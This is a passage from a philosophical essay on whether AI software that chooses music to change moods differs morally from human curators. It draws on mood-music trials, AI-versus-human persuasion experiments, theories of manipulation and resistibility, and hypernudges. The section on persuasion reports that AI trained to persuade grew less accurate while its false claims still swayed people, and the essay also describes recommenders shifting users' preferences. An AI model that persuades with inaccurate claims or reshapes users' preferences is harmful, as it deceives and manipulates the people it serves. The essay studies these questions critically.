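There is also much less data on moods than on skips. LUCID's records, which came from 939 people, held 57,822 song plays but only 5,319 reports of how a listener felt at the end of a session. A big streaming service has far more data on plays, but Chan and colleagues know of none that collects listeners' own reports of their feelings on a similar scale. Years of Tom's listening history may therefore make his app very good at guessing which songs he will finish without making it good at cheering him up.

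Chan and colleagues report that their method improved valence and arousal. However, these were moods predicted by the same simulated listener that had guided the software's training, so improvement was to be expected. The result shows that the training worked as intended, and it is a sensible check before real patients hear anything, but it does not show that any patient felt better.

The supermarket's software might be in a stronger position. The supermarket can directly measure what the software is meant to increase, such as time in the shop, without asking anybody how they feel. But all the customers hear the same music, so trying out many selections would take a long time. The tempo experiments do not show whether software is more effective, since they compared playlists that people had designed or assembled.

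### What trials of calming music have compared

Researchers have to measure moods to find out whether software is better at changing them, and what their results show depends heavily on what they compare the software's music with. Beating silence or noise shows that the music has an effect. Beating the same tracks in random order would show that the software's choices add something. The software would have to beat the listener's own choice or, better still, a skilled human curator's to show that it changes moods better than people do.

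*The effects of music & auditory beat stimulation on anxiety* (Mallik and Russo, 2022) tested an earlier version of LUCID's software on 163 people taking medication for anxiety. A human composer had written the tracks, and the software picked the sequence for each listener. Participants spent 24 minutes listening to the music alone, the music with auditory beats (tones close in pitch that the listener hears as a pulse), the beats alone, or pink noise (a steady hiss).

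Among the 93 participants with moderate anxiety, questionnaire scores for physical symptoms such as trembling fell by 3.4 points with music alone and by 2.1 with pink noise, a statistically significant difference. Scores for anxious thoughts fell by 3.4 points with music alone and by 4.4 with pink noise, but the groups were so small that this difference may be due to chance. Only the music with beats clearly did better than pink noise on both measures. Among people with high anxiety, the results of the four treatments did not clearly differ.

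A later trial, *Investigating the dose-response relationship between music and anxiety reduction* (Mullen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found that music with beats reduced anxiety more than pink noise did, whether people listened for 12, 24 or 36 minutes. The 36-minute session reduced bad moods more than the 12-minute one. LUCID is one of the researchers' affiliations, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

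Pink noise is an easy comparison to beat. Mullen and colleagues had planned for some people to listen to it for 36 minutes, but half of those who tried this in the pilot did not stick with it, and one pilot participant reported feeling sick and dizzy. More importantly, neither trial compared the software's playlists with the same tracks shuffled or with music a person had picked for the listener, so the trials can't separate the effect of the software's choices from the effect of lying down with headphones and pleasant music. Muzak's claims for its rising blocks of songs had the same gap.

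*A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression* (Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 commercial products, most of them apps, found in a search in January 2025. Some pick existing songs, some generate soundscapes, and some respond to signals from the body. The reviewers thought there was substantial evidence that music can relieve stress, anxiety and depression, but too little evidence about these products to say whether they work in ordinary use.

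The review contains one piece of indirect evidence about replacing people. Researchers have compared music therapy, in which a trained therapist works with the patient, with approaches in which patients mainly listen by themselves. Overall the two do about equally well, and in one pooled analysis of 55 studies of depression, the effect was about twice as large without the therapist. This is encouraging for apps because it suggests that nobody needs to be in the room. But the comparison is weak evidence about who chooses music best, because people often help to choose it in the listening approach too. Venkatesan and colleagues argue for apps mainly because they are cheap and therapists are scarce. They suspect that an app may do less for each patient, since trust in a therapist seems to be part of the treatment.

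Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which software and a skilled human curator choose from the same catalogue for the same listeners, and researchers measure the listeners' moods before and after. It would need one version in which the curator sees the listeners' histories, as the software does, to test who chooses better. In a second version, she would know only what a friend or a shop manager normally knows, which is closer to the choice people really face. Until someone does this, the claim that AI curates more effectively remains an unproven assumption in the two examples.

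### A human composer against a music generator

The closest thing to a direct comparison tested composing rather than curating. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) played four one-minute instrumentals to 152 people. Two were meant to be calming and two upbeat. In each pair, one piece came from Suno, an AI music generator, and the other from a producer at Myndstream, a wellness music company. Both pieces followed the same written brief. Lecamwasam is at the MIT Media Lab and Ray Chaudhuri is at Myndstream.

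Listeners were roughly evenly split over which piece they preferred, choosing the AI's music 51 per cent of the time and the human's 43 per cent. When asked which piece better conveyed the intended emotion, they chose the human's music over the AI's by 59 per cent to 34. The human's advantage was clearest in the upbeat pair. On a separate questionnaire about their own feelings, listeners reported feeling about equally relaxed after either calming piece.

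Some listeners were correctly told whether a human or an AI had made each piece, some were given swapped labels, and some had no labels and had to guess. People liked the AI's music more when they thought a person had made it. Of the listeners without labels who preferred the AI's calming piece, 94 per cent thought a person had made it. But the labels made no significant difference to which piece people judged more effective.

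This doesn't show that people are better at composing for effect, because the study used only one pair of pieces for each mood and the result may not hold beyond those four pieces. The listeners heard them in September 2024, and generators have had two years to improve since then. The researchers also used the first piece that Suno produced for each brief. One of the two organisations involved has a financial interest in the result, since it earns its income from the kind of music that won.

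Among people who preferred the human's music, 89 per cent also judged it more effective, but among those who preferred the AI's, only 55 per cent did. If people often prefer music they judge less effective, software that gives them what they prefer may not give them what works best. The evidence is limited because people's judgements of effectiveness, like their preferences, don't measure changes in mood.

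### AI against expert human persuaders

Researchers have directly compared AI systems with people in political persuasion, a kind of comparison that is missing for music curation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), both tried to change the minds of similar audiences. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared each change in rating with the change after a neutral chat about something else.

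To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament for members of the public and kept roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and researched them in advance. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
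|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The figure for the AI's lead after coaching comes from the second experiment alone, and the comparable figure before coaching is 6.0. The researchers found no one among the hundreds of debaters and members of the public who reliably matched the AI.

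In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, while the AI increased it by 21p.

The AI's lead seems to have come from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Under those limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds.

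The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. This agrees with earlier work. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people, found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Fitting the message to the individual and using a bigger model mattered less. The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

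Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. A few months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

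### Why the lead may not carry over to music

These experiments make it hard to claim that skilled people are the upper limit for every kind of influence. They also suggest that software built to increase one thing may make another worse, as the persuasive models became less accurate. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that playlist software that always chose the song with the highest predicted reward recommended from too narrow a range, which is one reason they kept their own software close to the older system.

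But the source of the AI's advantage in conversation is largely missing in music. Most songs make few factual claims, and instrumentals make none. Software also can't deliver music faster than a person can, so a playlist is rather like the conversation in which the AI had to type at human speed, where the best-prepared people did as well as the AI.

An AI curator's most likely advantage is what it can learn about the listener. In the political experiments, tailoring the message to the person mattered less than the AI's training and instructions. Tailoring could easily matter more in music. A good statistic about hospital waiting times may persuade most people, whereas a song that soothes one person can irritate another. So the persuasion results don't rule out a large advantage for AI curators, but they provide no evidence of one.

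Political persuasion and playlists also differ in what counts as success. A campaigner has failed if an opinion is back where it started after ten months, but a playlist that cheered Tom up for one evening would have done what Maya hoped. If AI turned out to be better at producing short-lived changes, their short duration would be a limitation in politics but no great drawback in music.

Finally, the human persuaders were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead might not hold against someone the listener knows and trusts. The supermarket manager is a stranger to most of her customers, but Maya is Tom's friend. Part of what cheers him up may be that she spent an evening choosing songs for him, and an app could pick the same songs without that effect.

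## Whether greater effectiveness alone makes a moral difference

Suppose Tom's app uses the same technique as Maya, for the same purpose and on the same listener, but works better. No published experiment shows that software can do this, but we can still test premise 4 of the parity argument, the claim that greater effectiveness alone would make no moral difference.

### More of the same result

Taken literally, premise 4 is false, because an influence that works better has bigger results. Say Tom rates his mood at 3 out of 10. Maya's playlist lifts it to 4 for the evening and the app's lifts it to 6. If cheering Tom up is good, the app does more good. Or say the manager's music keeps each customer in the supermarket two extra minutes and the software's keeps them ten. If keeping them there is bad for them, the software does more harm.

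In both cases, greater effectiveness enlarges a good or bad result without changing which it is, though it can change the overall verdict when it is close. Suppose customers enjoy the slow music enough that they would happily give up three minutes of their afternoon for it. With the manager's selections they lose two minutes and are one minute better off overall, but with the software's they lose ten and are seven minutes worse off.

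A playlist's benefits and harms don't always grow in proportion to its effectiveness. Losing two minutes to a playlist doesn't matter to most people, but losing ten may make someone miss the bus home. A playlist can also change a mood too much. If some of a listener's gloom is what gets him to apply for jobs, a playlist that removes all of it could be worse for him than one that only eases it. An AI that made the first playlist would still be the more effective curator, because it produced more of the change it aimed at.

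A defender of parity can accept all this. A surgeon who saves more patients than her colleague does more good, but being better at her job doesn't make her more respectful of any patient. The defender can therefore narrow premise 4 to the claim that how well an influence works makes no difference to whether, or how badly, it wrongs someone by the way it works on them. This version is harder to refute, but critics have two arguments against it, one about the chance of success and one about how hard the influence is to resist.

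### Whether a likelier success is a worse wrong

Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that successful manipulation is more seriously wrong the more likely it was to succeed. They defend this by assuming the opposite and deriving something absurd from it.

Suppose Beth has resolved to give up chocolate. A shop she visits plays music with a 90 per cent chance of breaking her resolution, and she gives in. Another shop has 25 customers who have made the same resolution, and it plays music with a 4 per cent chance of breaking each one's. Only Ben gives in. Assume the music in both shops is manipulative.

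1. If it is wrong to do something, it is usually wrong to attempt it. When the attempt was a long shot, failing is not much less wrong than succeeding. So the shop wrongs the 24 nearly as badly as it wrongs Ben.
2. Now assume that the chance of success makes no difference. Then Ben's shop wrongs him as badly as Beth's shop wrongs her.
3. It follows that the shop wrongs the 24 nearly as badly as the other shop wrongs Beth.
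4. That is implausible, because the 24 have a much weaker complaint than Beth does.
5. So the assumption in step 2 is false, and Beth suffers a substantially graver wrong than Ben.

Benn and Lazar attribute the difference to disrespect. Ben loses as much control over his choice as Beth does, but Benn and Lazar think an attempt that is almost certain to succeed shows more disrespect than one that is unlikely to. They use this argument to play down the wrong that targeted adverts do to individuals, since the adverts rarely work on any one person. The same argument implies that the wrong would grow if the adverts worked more often.

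The 24 may have some complaint even though nothing happened to them. Placani argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that deliberately imposing a risk on people without their consent can both wrong and harm them. This is compatible with step 4, which is only the claim that their complaint is much weaker than Beth's.

Step 1 is more doubtful. On Benn and Lazar's account, manipulation wrongs people in two ways: it overrides their will, and it treats them as inferiors. Ben suffers both wrongs, and the 24 suffer only the disrespect. So step 1 amounts to the claim that overriding someone's will adds little to the wrong, and anyone who thinks this is the main thing wrong with manipulation can reject that claim. Suppose overriding someone's will counts for 8 and the disrespect for 2. Then Beth and Ben each have a complaint of 10, the 24 each have a complaint of 2, and nothing absurd follows, even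 though the chance of success played no part in setting these numbers. On this view, a more effective shop wrongs more people without wronging any of them more gravely.

On a common view about luck, a successful assassin deserves no more blame than one who tries equally hard and fails. Ferrante (2010) defends this view in *Recasting the Problem of Resultant Luck*. It doesn't support step 1, because it concerns how much to blame the person who acts, and Ben is complaining about what the shop did to him. In defending the view, Ferrante even assumes it would be implausible to say that actual consequences play no part in making acts wrong.

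### Whether disrespect follows probability

Besides the reductio, there is a direct argument in Lazar's *Risky Killing* (2017) that a harm is a worse wrong the greater the risk the agent knowingly took in causing it. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the site has been quiet and she puts the chance that anyone is inside at 1 per cent. In another, she hears a voice that might be a television and puts the chance at 80 per cent. Most philosophers would say Allie is more to blame in the second version, or that she acted wrongly given what she believed. Lazar thinks the killing itself is also a worse wrong.

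Lazar reaches this conclusion by working out what her choice implies about her values. Let B be the value she places on the profits from demolition and V the value she places on not killing an innocent person. If she goes ahead when the chance of killing someone is 80 per cent, B must be at least 0.8 × V, so sparing a life is worth at most 1.25 times the profits to her. If the chance is 1 per cent, B need only be at least 0.01 × V, so a life could be worth up to 100 times the profits. Going ahead at the higher risk therefore shows far less regard for whoever might be inside. Lazar focuses on killing but says the same holds for other harms.

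The calculation gives a different answer for music, because Allie profits whether or not anyone dies, while the manager profits only if the music works. Let p be the chance that it gets a customer to buy something against her better judgement. Let B now be the value the manager sets on the sale, and V the value she sets on leaving the customer's judgement alone. Playing the music makes sense to her if

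p × B ≥ p × V

and p cancels out. Whether the chance is 4 per cent or 90, all her choice reveals is that she values the sale at least as much as the customer's judgement. If the music also costs her something to play, the long shot looks worse. At a cost of £1 per customer, she must value the sale above the customer's judgement by at least £1.11 when the chance is 90 per cent, and by at least £25 when it is 4 per cent. Someone who goes to that much trouble for so slim a chance of manipulating people hardly seems the more respectful of the two.

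So when success is the aim, a higher chance of success may show only that the curator is more skilful. Lazar maintains that his view also covers intentional killing, and disrespect may involve more than the trade-offs a choice reveals. But the inference that works for Allie does not apply to the shop.

Lazar's other, stronger argument is that people have an interest in being secure, meaning that they avoid wrongful harm reliably rather than by luck. Customers with a 4 per cent chance of being swayed by the music are fairly secure, but Beth needed luck to leave without the chocolate. This is some reason to mind an effective influence more than a weak one, whatever the manager's attitude. The reason is modest in a supermarket, because much less is at stake than when someone relies on luck to stay alive.

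For Lazar, the probabilities that count are the agent's own, provided that she holds them sincerely and sanely. Disrespect would then increase with how effective the curator believes the music to be. A manager who believed Milliman's figures would show more disrespect than a better-informed one whose software has a small but real effect. Given how weak the evidence for tempo's effect is, human curators may well be more overconfident than AI ones.

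Each person's risk can't be all that matters either. Lazar (2015) used the argument to explain why killing civilians in war is worse than killing soldiers: civilians are more likely to be innocent. Benbaji (2018), in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, replies with a case adapted from Victor Tadros, in which a bomber can kill 1,000 out of a million civilians or 1,000 out of 10,000 soldiers. Each civilian faces a risk of one in a thousand, and each soldier a risk of one in ten. If the risk of being hit matters as much as the chance of being innocent, the lower risk to each civilian offsets much of what made killing civilians worse, even though the same number of people die.

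Even if all these difficulties were resolved, the probability argument would apply only to influences that are already disrespectful. It could show that the supermarket's software does a more serious wrong than the manager, but not that Tom's app does anything wrong, because Maya's playlist is not disrespectful and a better chance of success would not make it disrespectful.

### Saghai's test of control

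Even an innocent influence might become objectionable by growing too strong to resist. Saghai's test of resistibility is whether someone who didn't want the effect could avoid it without effort, so avoiding it through willpower doesn't count.

To resist an influence easily, people need to be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from giving in to it. The influence must not seriously weaken either ability or act on people when either is already weak. People can notice an influence without being told about it. Saghai cites research suggesting that the mind roughly monitors whether our actions fit our goals. A shopper with a bus to catch may notice that she is dawdling, even if she has never heard of research on musical tempo. She is less likely to notice if she is tired, stressed or distracted, and music seems to sway shoppers most when they are distracted.

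Saghai gives a television advert for a medicine as an example of an influence that fails the test. A flat voice reads the side effects while the screen shows butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist the advert, but not easily, because the pictures draw their attention away from the warning.

The test suits some listeners better than others. Tom wants to feel better, and the playlist helps him do so. The slow music works against the customer who has a bus to catch. But most customers probably have no view about how long to spend in a supermarket, and the music sets a pace they hadn't chosen. Saghai first said that the test doesn't apply to people like this, because someone with no preference has no wish to resist. He later said that such influences may or may not be easily resistible. This gap is awkward because, in North's view, shop music mainly sways people without strong preferences.

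### Objections from Wertheimer and Bovens

Other philosophers doubt that the strength of an influence matters at all. Wertheimer, in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, finds resistibility elusive and asks whether an influence can be easy to resist if hardly anyone resists it. He also points out that an offer can be too good to refuse without making anyone less free. Someone who doubles her salary by changing jobs may have found the offer irresistible, but she has no complaint. Wertheimer concludes that freedom depends on how an influence works, not on how much control it exerts.

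He also objects that when an influence works by changing what people want, it is hard to say whether they could easily have refused if they hadn't wanted to. For example, someone with diabetes ignores all advice to exercise until he hears that the disease can cause impotence, and then he wants to exercise. Music often changes what people want. Tom might not want company at six o'clock but want it very much an hour later, after the brighter songs.

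In *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, Bovens says some irresistible influences are welcome. He imagines a health campaign so successful that people who used to eat a Big Mac for breakfast could no longer bring themselves to do it, even if they wanted to. The campaign controls them by Saghai's test, and Bovens thinks it is better for that. He anticipates the reply that breakfast is too trivial to matter, so he also imagines a campaign against child abuse that leaves parents unable to hit their children in a rage. People care a great deal about deciding how to bring up their children, yet he doesn't think this campaign fails to respect their freedom.

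Bovens is troubled by influences that change people without their taking part. Customers in a cafeteria that puts the healthy food first come to like that food by choosing it, even though the layout affects their choices. If a government spliced subliminal images into films to encourage organ donation, and published a full list of the images beforehand, people could know about the influence and still object, because they would have no part in the change in themselves. By this standard, Tom does better than the supermarket's customers because he can skip a song that grates.

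Bovens and Wertheimer each give the parity argument some support. If only the mechanism or the process matters, an AI that uses the same one as a person, but more effectively, does nothing worse to anyone, and the restated premise 4 is true.

Saghai, in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, answers that the degree of control is morally relevant but does not by itself make an influence wrong. He thinks it matters when the influence interferes with liberties that help people run their own lives. Interfering with the most important of these liberties requires a stronger justification, which is sometimes available. He could therefore say that the campaign against child abuse is both controlling and justified. That seems a fair reply to Bovens, whose example shows that we approve of the campaign, not that its degree of control is morally irrelevant. Saghai's view gives little help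 to critics of supermarket music, since deciding how long to stay in a supermarket is hardly central to running one's life.

Saghai doesn't directly answer Wertheimer's question about influences that people rarely resist. An invented example can.

### One hundred listeners

A hostel plays music in its lounge at 10 p.m. to make guests sleepy. Of the 100 people there, 80 would welcome feeling sleepy, and 20 would not because they have essays to finish. On different nights, a human curator and two AI systems, A and B, choose from the same records.

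| Curator | Willing guests who grow sleepy (of 80) | Unwilling guests who grow sleepy (of 20) | Total | Share of unwilling guests who stay alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 2 | 42 | 90% |
| System A | 72 | 2 | 74 | 90% |
| System B | 72 | 15 | 87 | 25% |

Both systems are more effective than the human. System A's whole advantage comes from guests who wanted to be sleepy, and guests with essays to write can work on them as easily as before. System B's music is harder to resist, because it also puts three-quarters of the guests with essays to sleep.

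This answers Wertheimer. An influence can be easy to resist even if people rarely resist it, because few of them may want to. Nine in ten willing guests go along with system A's music, but only one in ten unwilling guests do. The overall success rate combines the two groups, so it is a poor guide to control. A third system might move 27 willing guests and 15 unwilling ones. With a total of 42, it would be no more effective than the human, yet exactly as hard to resist as system B.

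The counts are only a stand-in for effort, which is what Saghai cares about. If the 18 guests who stayed alert under system A did so by pinching themselves, its music was not easy to resist. The counts also depend on when someone asks the guests what they want. Under system B, a few might decide halfway through that the essay can wait, and anyone who asked them at eleven would count them as willing.

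If being sleepy is good for those who want it and bad for those who don't, system A is better than the human, because it helps 32 more people and hinders no more. System B helps the same 32 but hinders 13 others. If the hostel's software were designed to maximise the number of sleepy guests, however, it would favour system B's songs, which make 87 guests sleepy rather than 74. Its designers could subtract points for every unwilling guest who dozed off, if they could tell who was unwilling.

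The published trials of calming music can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of system, because their participants had anxiety and presumably wanted to feel calmer. If one of these trials showed software doing better than a human curator, the gain would be like system A's. The trial still wouldn't show how the same playlist affects people who would rather stay as they are.

### Doubts about control, and another kind of harm

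Some sceptics doubt that anything online works like system B. In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) describes and rejects what he calls the control argument. The argument is that some stimuli, including apps, adverts and recommendations, capture attention automatically and people cannot prevent this. Because losing control of one's attention for long periods is harmful, these technologies would therefore be harmful.

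White objects that the argument wrongly assumes that either a person's goals direct her attention or a flashing screen seizes it. Psychologists have found that past experience, rewards and feelings also direct attention, in ways that fit neither description. He adds that targeted adverts mostly fail. When banner adverts first appeared in 1994, 44 per cent of people who saw them clicked, and now fewer than 1 per cent do. White suggests that people have learned to ignore them, and cites experiments in which people got better at dealing with distractions they had met before.

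A low success rate is better evidence about control than a high one. If fewer than one person in a hundred clicks on a banner advert, most of those who want to ignore it must be succeeding, unless hardly anyone wants to. So White's evidence is good against the claim that banner adverts control people. It is weaker against Saghai's kind of worry, which requires only that resisting takes effort, not that people are helpless. It is also weaker evidence about music, because people can decline to click, but their mood can change without their doing anything.

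White thinks the real harm is in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture and value collapse. In value capture, someone starts with a rich and rather vague value, such as health, and comes across a simple number that stands for it, such as the step count on a fitness tracker. The number comes to dominate her thinking, and her life gets worse. In value collapse, the number also narrows her attention, so she stops noticing things that would have shown her what it leaves out.

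This could happen to Tom. Suppose the app asks him every evening how cheerful he feels, and he gradually comes to think of recovery as a rising score. An hour of its music reliably adds two points, while talking to Maya about his old job adds none and sometimes loses him one. He could stop listening at any time, but he sees less of Maya, even though talking to her might have done him more good.

The evidence for value collapse is thinner than the evidence against the control argument. White relies partly on an experiment in which people learned to associate a colour with money, and the colour still slowed them down in later tasks where it was irrelevant. He admits that relying on it may confuse values with rewards, and that the experiment does not closely resemble life online. He also accepts that the capture of a value by a number is not always harmful.

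If he is right, though, there is a kind of harm that neither effectiveness nor resistibility measures. The app could narrow what Tom cares about without cheering him up at all. It would still pass Saghai's test, because Tom could easily put it down if he wanted to, but he would no longer want to. White suggests in a note that any improvement in adverts and recommendations will come from getting better at shaping people's values and motivation, not from literally controlling anyone. A curator that improved in this way might never look like system B, because fewer and fewer guests would be unwilling.

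### Where easy resistance ends

If systems like B do exist, we may want to know where control begins. The human and system A move 10 per cent of the unwilling guests, and system B moves 75. It would be hard to justify drawing the line at 30 per cent rather than 29. Saghai uses two thresholds, one below which an influence leaves people substantially in control and one above which it substantially controls them, with unclear cases in between. This reflects the uncertainty better than a single line, but we would still have to decide where to put each threshold.

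One way to make the line less arbitrary is to base it on how the music affects people's ability to resist it, rather than on a percentage. Tiredness weakens that ability, so music that makes people sleepy becomes harder to resist as it plays. A guest who could have resisted it at ten may not be able to at half past. This is a reason to worry about system B's music without having to choose a number. It also suggests that the line may fall in different places for different effects, since cheerful music doesn't obviously stop people from noticing that they are cheerful.

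Percentages also don't show who is affected. Saghai judges resistibility by the average member of the group, and the average unwilling guest copes well with the human's music. But the two who don't could be the same two every night, perhaps because they work early shifts and are exhausted by ten. They can't easily resist the music, whoever picks it. Saghai recognises that an influence that is mild for most people may be much stronger for a vulnerable minority, and he holds health campaigners responsible for such effects if they could reasonably have predicted them.

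A critic of premise 4 can argue without a threshold that the reason against an influence gets steadily stronger as the influence becomes harder for unwilling people to avoid. On this view, system B's music is more objectionable than system A's, and a slightly weaker version of B's music would be slightly less objectionable. The restated premise is then false if the degree of control matters at all, which Wertheimer and Bovens dispute.

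Only people who have to make rules, such as the hostel's owner, need a threshold. Her exact figure will be arbitrary, like a speed limit of 30 rather than 31, but that is no objection to having a limit. She should set it roughly according to what the unwilling guests stand to lose. If they would lose an hour's work on an essay, she might accept music that makes a few of them sleepy. But if the 20 are about to drive home, the two whom the human curator makes sleepy are already too many.

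## Whether the AI is using the same technique

The hostel's two AI systems chose from the same records as the human curator, and the example left open how they did better. A system might simply be better at picking sleepy records, as one DJ might be better than another. Or it might do something the human never did, such as watch for each guest's first yawn and save the slowest record for that moment. Premise 1 of the parity argument, that the AI uses the same technique as the person, is true if the system only picks better records and false if it watches for yawns.

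If the premise is false, we can't conclude anything about Tom's app from Maya's innocence. The app might still be acceptable, but we would have to judge its methods on their own merits. Four methods seem most likely to make a difference: inferring moods from data that people gave for another purpose, adjusting to each response, finding people's weaknesses by trial and error, and acting when people are vulnerable.

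### Inferring a mood from other data

Tom never told his music app that he had lost his job. But its records might show that he now plays music at eleven on weekday mornings, skips anything lively and no longer plays his running playlist. Software could infer from this that he is low. Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* lists the kinds of data that emotion-recognition systems already use, including what people write, what they click and how fast they scroll.

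Farina accepts that researchers still dispute how accurate these systems are, because the same signs can mean different things in different cultures and situations. Plenty of contented people play sad songs, for example. She worries about what happens if the systems become more accurate. A system that could tell what someone feels, and had data on what he tends to do when he feels that way, could cause the behaviour by causing the feeling.

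Maya can also infer from Tom's voice that he is low, though he didn't phone to give her that information. Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, doubts that observing people sets algorithms apart. Door-to-door political campaigners keep track of whom they have spoken to, and later remind their own side's voters to vote. He also doubts that algorithms are unusually opaque, since he can only guess how a bookshop owner decides which books to display. He thinks the major differences are the amount of data, the precision of the targeting and the speed.

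But Tom knows roughly what Maya can see and hear. If he doesn't want her to know how he feels, he can sound cheerful or let the phone ring. He can't do this with the app, because he doesn't know which of his habits give him away. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) points out in *'Hypernudge'* that such systems rely on correlations that people could not detect unaided. So the app takes away some of the control Tom has, among friends, over what he reveals, and this looks like a difference in kind.

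Inferring a listener's emotions isn't always wrong. Farina sees a problem when people would refuse if asked, when they don't know the system is reading their emotions, or when they know but don't know what for. Tom chose a playlist labelled for lifting his mood, so he knows the purpose, though he may not know how much the app infers. He would have a much stronger complaint if the company used the same inference to sell him sleeping pills.

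### Adjusting to every response

Maya's playlist doesn't change once she has sent it. Yeung compares fixed influences like this to a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. Yeung contrasts the speed hump with Google Maps, which also doesn't force drivers to follow its directions, but works out a new route from their current location if they ignore one.

She calls this kind of influence a "hypernudge", meaning a nudge that software keeps revising for each person. The software changes what someone sees in response to his behaviour, his surroundings and trends across the whole population. Data about him also goes back to the designers, who may find other uses for it.

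Spotify's published experiment doesn't fit this description, because its software was fixed before real listeners heard its choices. The system that slowed the music when a student's wristband showed rising tension fits better.

People also adjust as they go. A parent sings more softly as the baby's eyes close, and a DJ changes the record when the dance floor empties. What may be new is how much use software can make of a refusal. Suppose a customer wants to leave the supermarket, and she has a 90 per cent chance of resisting any one song chosen to keep her there. If the software tries ten songs and each is a fresh chance, the probability that she resists them all is

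0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So although each song is easy to resist, the series isn't. If the software also learns from her first five refusals, and cuts her chance of resisting each later song to 80 per cent, the result is

0.9⁵ × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.19

Treating each song as a fresh chance to sway the listener probably exaggerates the effect. Someone who has ignored five songs may be someone music doesn't affect, and people can get better at ignoring things. The calculation also applies to a friend who keeps asking until you give in. But it shows why testing single songs could miss what makes an adjusting playlist hard to resist.

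It also matters who chose the goal. Google Maps recalculates to get the driver where he wants to go. An app that changes the playlist when a song grates on Tom does much the same for him, while the supermarket's software would be steering customers towards a longer visit that they never asked for. Christiano's example of a harmless hypernudge is an online bookshop's recommendations, which he mostly ignores because he knows the literature.

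Adjustment could also change the listener instead of the playlist. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes a concern that recommendation software may shift people's preferences to make them easier to predict, because it gets better results with predictable people. In a simulation by a Berkeley group, recommendations changed artificial users' preferences in ways that would not have happened naturally. Burtell and Woodside say it is unclear whether this happens to real people. If it does, an app might do better by its own measure once Tom liked only slow piano music, but Maya would hardly think it had got better at choosing songs for him.

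### Finding weaknesses by trial

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (*Moral Philosophy and Politics*, 2025), Graff imagines a woman called Alice who sees photo after photo of her friends at parties on a social media site one evening and begins to feel that her own life is dull. Then an advert for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. The site's software had detected that people like Alice often click on such adverts after seeing such photos, especially in the evening, and nobody at the company needed to know why.

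Supermarket software could find something similar. One song might keep lonely customers in the shop longer, and the software would keep playing it even if it measured only the length of visits. A manager who noticed which customers the song worked on could decide to leave them alone. If nobody knows that the song works through loneliness, nobody can make that decision. Graff describes the training as blind to reasons, since a click counts the same whether the person had a good reason to click or merely felt insecure.

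But people have always used things that work without knowing why. Parents may well have kept singing certain lullabies because their babies fell asleep, and a shopkeeper may stick with whatever music was playing on a good day. People can find harmless influences this way as well as harmful ones. So trial and error isn't wrong in itself, but it makes it easier to exploit a weakness without realising.

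Not realising may be a poor excuse. Farina takes from Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) the idea that people can manipulate others through carelessness, as when someone spreads a rumour online without caring whether it is true. A supermarket that lets its software keep whatever works, and never checks whom it works on, seems careless in this way. A manager who ran the same trials by hand would seem careless too.

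Graff also gives a version of the story in which a friend's message replaces the advert. Alice has been scrolling through the same sort of photos and feels just as insecure when her friend Brandon messages her to suggest the concert. She says yes for the same bad reasons, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he knew nothing about her mood and would have sent the message anyway. In the original story, though, the site showed her the photos and the advert because of how they affect people like her. Graff draws on Pepp and colleagues, who hold that an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to have that effect helps explain why it happened.

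The test is good at separating accidental influences from selected ones, but it doesn't separate people from machines. Maya put the bright songs on her playlist because they tend to cheer people up, so neither she nor the manager can use Brandon's excuse. This alone doesn't make her manipulative, since the test gives only a necessary condition.

### Choosing a vulnerable moment

Christiano argues that whether an act manipulates someone depends on that person's condition. The book recommendations that barely affect him might strongly affect someone less well informed. He imagines needing urgent treatment to stay alive, knowing almost nothing about medicine and having to decide quickly. A company that wanted to sell him the most expensive treatment could then nearly make the choice for him. A conscientious doctor could advise the same frightened patient without manipulating him.

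Software may be able to detect such moments. Graff cites an internal Facebook document, leaked to *The Australian* in 2017, which claimed that the company could tell when teenagers, some as young as 14, felt "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied that it had used this information to target adverts.

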